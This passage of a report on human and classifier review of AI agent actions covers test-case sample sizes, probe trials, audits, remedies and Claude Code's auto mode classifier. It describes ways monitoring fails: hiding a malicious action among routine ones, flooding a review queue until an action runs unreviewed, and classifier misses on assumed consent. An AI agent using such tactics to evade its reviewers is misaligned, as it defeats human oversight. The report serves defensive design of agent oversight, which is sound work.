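The 1.96 sets a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power). Distinguishing a hit rate of 0.8 from one of 0.6 takes 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 test cases per condition. Distinguishing 0.8 from 0.7 takes about 290.

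An operator can detect the effect of volume on accuracy with far fewer test cases by comparing very different volumes. On the illustrative accuracy curve, h = 0.9 − 0.0006V, detecting the difference in accuracy between 100 and 200 reviews a day takes about 670 test cases per condition, while detecting the difference between 100 and 440 takes about 70.

Even a rough estimate of the slope is useful. With 80 test cases at 100 reviews a day and 80 at 440, the 95% confidence interval for the slope would run from about 0.0002 to 0.0010 per review. If the hit rate for a very short queue is known to be 0.9, an operator using the low end of that interval would choose about 302 reviews a day, for a net benefit of about 1,869 units. An operator using the high end would choose about 148, for a net benefit of about 1,943. Both benefits are below the 1,975 at the joint optimum but above the 1,798 from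 the self-consistent threshold.

The formula assumes that all answers are independent. The operator can learn little about other reviewers from 80 answers by one person, so it should spread the tests across reviewers. At one test case per reviewer per day, each condition needs 80 reviewer-days.

### Separating volume from base rate

Lowering the threshold changes the volume and the base rate together. An operator can separate them by sometimes showing the reviewer only a random part of the queue, which shortens it without changing the expected base rate. For the illustrative agent, three conditions are enough:

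| Queue | Review threshold | Actions shown to the reviewer | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and concentrated | 0.05 | all 190 | 15.8% |
| Short and diluted | 0.02 | a random 190 of 490 | 8.0% |
| Long and diluted | 0.02 | all 490 | 8.0% |

The two short queues differ only in dilution, and the two diluted queues differ only in volume. A second reviewer can check the 300 actions left out of the short diluted queue before they run.

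The difference in reviewer accuracy between the short, concentrated queue and the long, diluted one is the total effect of lowering the threshold, which is needed to find the joint optimum. Separating the effect of volume from the effect of rarity helps the operator choose a remedy. A second reviewer could help if volume causes the misses, but if rarity causes them, splitting the queue between two reviewers would leave harmful actions just as rare in each half.

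The operator should assign the conditions to days or reviewers at random. Otherwise, long queues may fall on days when reviewers are also busy with other work. The same test cases should appear in every condition, because the harmful actions that a lower threshold adds may be harder to recognise. Placing the test cases at random points in the session also shows how accuracy changes during it. Habits can take weeks to form, so a one-day condition may miss part of the effect.

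### How test cases change the reviewer

Test cases can distort the hit rate they are meant to measure, because they raise the base rate of harmful actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a daily queue of 490 actions contains a harmful one about every second day. Adding five test cases a day raises the base rate from 0.1% to 1.1%. This may make the reviewer more alert, which would raise the measured hit rate above what it would be without the tests. Comparing hit rates at two test frequencies would show how large this effect is.

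The extra alertness may be valuable in itself. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which students searched displays for rare letters. The researchers added "probe" trials, which always contained a target and, in most conditions, gave feedback after the student answered.

In the first experiment, 102 people searched for a T that appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Scattering 50 probes through the task raised the hit rate on the ordinary trials. A single block of 50 trials with feedback, half of which contained a target, also raised it. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition.

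The second experiment had two targets, a T and an O, and varied how many probes contained each. People found a target more often when more of the probes contained it. When every probe contained the same letter, detection of the other didn't improve. If this holds for agent review, test cases about deleted files won't make a reviewer better at noticing a leaked password.

Eye tracking in the third experiment helped explain why. The hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, although people didn't look at significantly more items before giving up. They looked first at shapes that resembled the more frequent probe target, so they looked at more of the targets before giving up. The fourth experiment left out the feedback for some participants. Probes still helped them find the frequently probed letter, which suggests that people were responding to how often they saw targets. Probes helped people find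 the rarely probed letter only when they got feedback.

Airports already use a version of this method. Many countries require a system that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and notifies screeners immediately when they find one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that hadn't, but the performance data are classified.

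#### Catch trials against double screening

Test cases look less attractive when the time they take could be used another way. In Australian breast screening, two people read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, asked whether it would be better to use one first reader per image and spend the time saved on "catch trials", extra images that always contain a target. These raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the extra images and got feedback on them.

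When students searched for letters on a noisy background, the catch trials probably raised hits, and probably false alarms too. Chen and Howe put the odds that sensitivity had improved at only about 3 to 1. When the targets were more realistic (fuzzy discs that stood in for tumours), false alarms almost tripled to about 20% and sensitivity stayed about the same. They concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial.

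Each experiment had only 14 first readers, none of them a radiologist, so the result doesn't rule out a modest gain. The result also fits the probe experiments. Letters in a clean display are easy to tell apart, so people could look harder for targets without raising many false alarms. The fuzzy discs resembled the background, so people made mistakes when they became more willing to report a target. Agent review is more like the search for fuzzy discs, because a dangerous command often looks like a harmless one.

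In the illustrative example, frequent test cases would be hard to justify. At the joint optimum of 195 reviews a day, adding 50 test cases costs 100 units in reviews and lowers the hit rate by three points, which costs another 91. To make up for this, the test cases would have to raise the hit rate by more than six points. The average gains in the third and fourth probe experiments were 7.6 and 5.7 points, with probes making up a quarter of all trials. If the false-rejection rate also rose from 7% to 20%, the reviewer would wrongly stop about 21 more actions a day at 10 units each, which would cancel a six-point gain. Five test cases a day cost only about 19 units, so it is practical to use them for measurement even where frequent test cases aren't worthwhile as a remedy.

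### Audits of approved and unreviewed actions

Test cases show how reviewers handle harms that the operator thought of, and independent audits can reveal other harms. In an audit, a second person examines a random sample of the actions that the reviewer approved and another of those that ran without review. The unreviewed sample also shows whether the risk score has become too low, which the reviewer's decisions can't reveal.

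Audits need large samples when harm is rare. If n random audits find nothing harmful, the operator can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below α once n reaches

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

The formula requires 299 audits for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, uses it as a best case and adds an allowance for old evidence. If the true rate might have risen by half a percentage point since the audits, the audits must show a rate below 0.5% to support a limit of 1%, which takes 598 audits. Deng also proves that past audits can't guarantee anything about current risk unless the operator assumes some limit on how fast that risk changes.

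In Deng's study of fraud checks, a model scores each transaction, and the system can automatically approve transactions in a given score range only if recent random audits support it. Everything else goes to an analyst. The analysts also carry out the audits, so each audit uses some of the time that automation is meant to save.

In a dataset of online payments, with the results of audits arriving three days late, total human review depended on the audit rate as follows:

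| Share of transactions audited | Share reviewed by a person, including audits |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At a 5% audit rate, the system had too little evidence to automate as much as it could have. Above 10%, the extra audits took more time than automation saved. On one day at 10%, analysts decided 490 of 3,267 payments and audited another 308, so audits made up 39% of their work.

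The best audit rate varies by dataset. In two other datasets, one of card payments and one of Bitcoin transactions, review was lowest at a 20% audit rate when results arrived without delay. Late results make auditing less useful. For the card payments, at a 10% audit rate, the evidence supported some automation 25.4% of the time when results arrived immediately and 2.9% of the time when they took seven hours.

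Deng simulated the audits and delays on historical data without real analysts, so every audit gives the right answer and nobody tires. These figures understate the drawbacks of high audit rates if the people who review an agent's actions also audit them, because each audit lengthens their queue. Separate auditors would not add to that queue and would be less likely to repeat the reviewer's mistakes.

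### Remedies for each link in the loop

Once the operator knows where the reviewer loses accuracy, the choice of remedy depends on which link it acts on.

| Remedy | Link it acts on | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume cap or workload-dependent threshold | Threshold to volume | More unreviewed actions, or a waiting agent | Someone floods the queue |
| Separate queues by risk | Volume and base rate to accuracy | Harm is very rare in the low-risk queue | The score misranks harmful actions |
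| Showing each action's risk | Base rate to accuracy | Little | The score is wrong and the reviewer trusts it |
| Faster verification | Volume to accuracy | Building and running the tools | The reviewer doesn't look, or the tool hides the danger |
| More reviewers | Volume to accuracy | Pay | Rarity causes the misses, or reviewers share blind spots |
| Smaller threshold changes | Accuracy to next threshold | A slower response to real changes | The rule leads to a bad threshold |
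| A classifier instead of most prompts | Threshold to volume | Misses that no person sees | Its errors go untested |

#### Limits on volume

The evidence for caps and workload-dependent thresholds comes mainly from simulations, including FALCON and Turan's model of coding agents. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among routine ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attacker who used 50 routine actions succeeded 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker used about 100 routine actions. With 250, it succeeded about 80% of the time, which was also the highest rate under the stricter 88% policy.

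If the threshold rises with workload, an attacker can also flood the queue until the malicious action falls below the threshold and runs without review. Reaching the cap should therefore slow the agent down instead of letting the excess through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists added delay as one response to overload. It also recommends tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour and the time spent on each request, which could reveal an overload before enough test results have come in.

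#### Separate queues and visible scores

Separate queues keep the riskiest actions from being diluted by safer ones, but the gain may be small. Suppose two reviewers share the illustrative agent's 490 actions at a threshold of 0.02. If they divide the queue at random, each reviews 245 and together they stop about 29.5 harmful actions a day. If one takes the 150 riskiest and the other takes the remaining 340, they stop about 30.4. This calculation includes only the effect of volume. The base rate of harmful actions would also differ, at 18% in the high-risk queue and 3% in the low-risk one, so the first reviewer might become more alert and the second less so.

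Showing reviewers the score may achieve much of this without dividing the work. In the earlier calculation, an ideal reviewer who used each action's own risk still caught nearly all the riskiest harmful actions after dilution. The probe experiments offer indirect support, since people adjusted their search to how common each target was. But those people learned how common the targets were by seeing them, and a score shown beside a command may not have the same effect.

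A wrong score can also make the reviewer perform worse. An ideal reviewer with a sensitivity of 2, who counts a miss as ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, stops 93% of harmful actions scored at 20%. If the system mistakenly scores the same actions at 1%, the reviewer stops only 44% of them. An operator could test whether showing scores helps more than it harms by showing them on a random half of the test cases, including some with misleadingly low scores.

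#### Faster checks and more people

Approval prompts often leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and in 31 the prompt showed a command instead of its effect on the files. For example, approving a short command that runs a setup script authorises whatever code is inside the script. A preview of the files that would change could make the check quicker and better, although the reports don't measure how much it would help.

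In the time-budget example, if a better prompt cut the average time to spot a danger from two minutes to one, the joint optimum would move from 108 reviews a day to about 178, and its net benefit would rise from 1,985 units to 2,380.

A second reviewer who took half the queue would raise the hit rate by the same amount, because the reviewers would have twice as many minutes between them for the same actions. Hiring that person is worthwhile if it costs less than about 395 units a day on top of the cost already counted for each review. Better prompts and extra people both help only if reviewers use the time to check, and someone who approves out of habit may just finish sooner.

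Another remedy is to have two people review the same action, but the evidence for it is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. If each reviewer misses 30% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, only 9% will get past both, but if they always miss the same ones, the second reviewer adds nothing. Sending the same test cases to both would show how often their misses overlap.

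Smaller threshold changes are the cheapest remedy, but they help only with the swings under the loss rule.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated classifier. Anthropic introduced it as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). It is now the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation page, although some organisations' settings override this.

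In auto mode, the user's permission rules apply first. Most read-only actions and edits within the project then go ahead, and a second model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls, so neither the agent nor text on a malicious web page can influence it directly. Auto mode also suspends the broad rules that many people had created to avoid permission prompts, such as one that lets any Python command run.

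If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a wrong block usually means the agent has to try once more. Wrong blocks happen on about 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. Each check also takes some time and, on some plans, adds to the customer's bill.

Using a classifier that doesn't tire removes the effect of volume on accuracy. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat in long sessions, so the fixed-rate rule needs no correction for workload. The classifier stopped 83% of the 52 real dangerous actions in Anthropic's test. At that rate, it would stop about 38 of the illustrative agent's 46 expected harms if it checked all 990 actions, compared with about 24 for the human reviewer at the joint optimum. Because the test included only 52 dangerous actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 91%, which would mean stopping 32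 to 42 harms.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history. A weakness in the classifier affects every session that uses it, whereas people's mistakes vary from person to person. Attackers can also search for such weaknesses. Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier.

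#### The return to manual approval

When repeated blocks cause manual prompts to return, auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the prompted action. In an automated run, where there is no user to prompt, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues its other work.

The prompts that reach a person this way are rare and probably more dangerous on average than ordinary ones, which should help. But according to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks enough information about the user's systems. A user who learns this may expect every fallback prompt to be a false alarm and approve it to restore uninterrupted work. No published test measures how well people judge these prompts.

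An operator can also set a rule that requires a person to approve selected actions, such as every push to a shared code repository, even in auto mode. Like a high review threshold, this produces a short queue of important decisions. The rule matches the command as written, so it may miss the same action when the command is written differently.

Asking a person to check everything the classifier allows would recreate the original problem in a worse form. In the illustrative example, about 948 actions would remain, and only eight of them would be harmful, a base rate of 0.8%. The operator would do better to audit a random sample and test the classifier with known dangerous actions. The operator can run these tests as often as they like, since testing doesn't tire the classifier or make it more alert.

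People who rarely review anything may lose the skill. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving some decisions for people, to keep them engaged and in practice. Those decisions use the same limited attention as any other review, so they should include enough harmful cases, real or simulated, to be worth reviewing.
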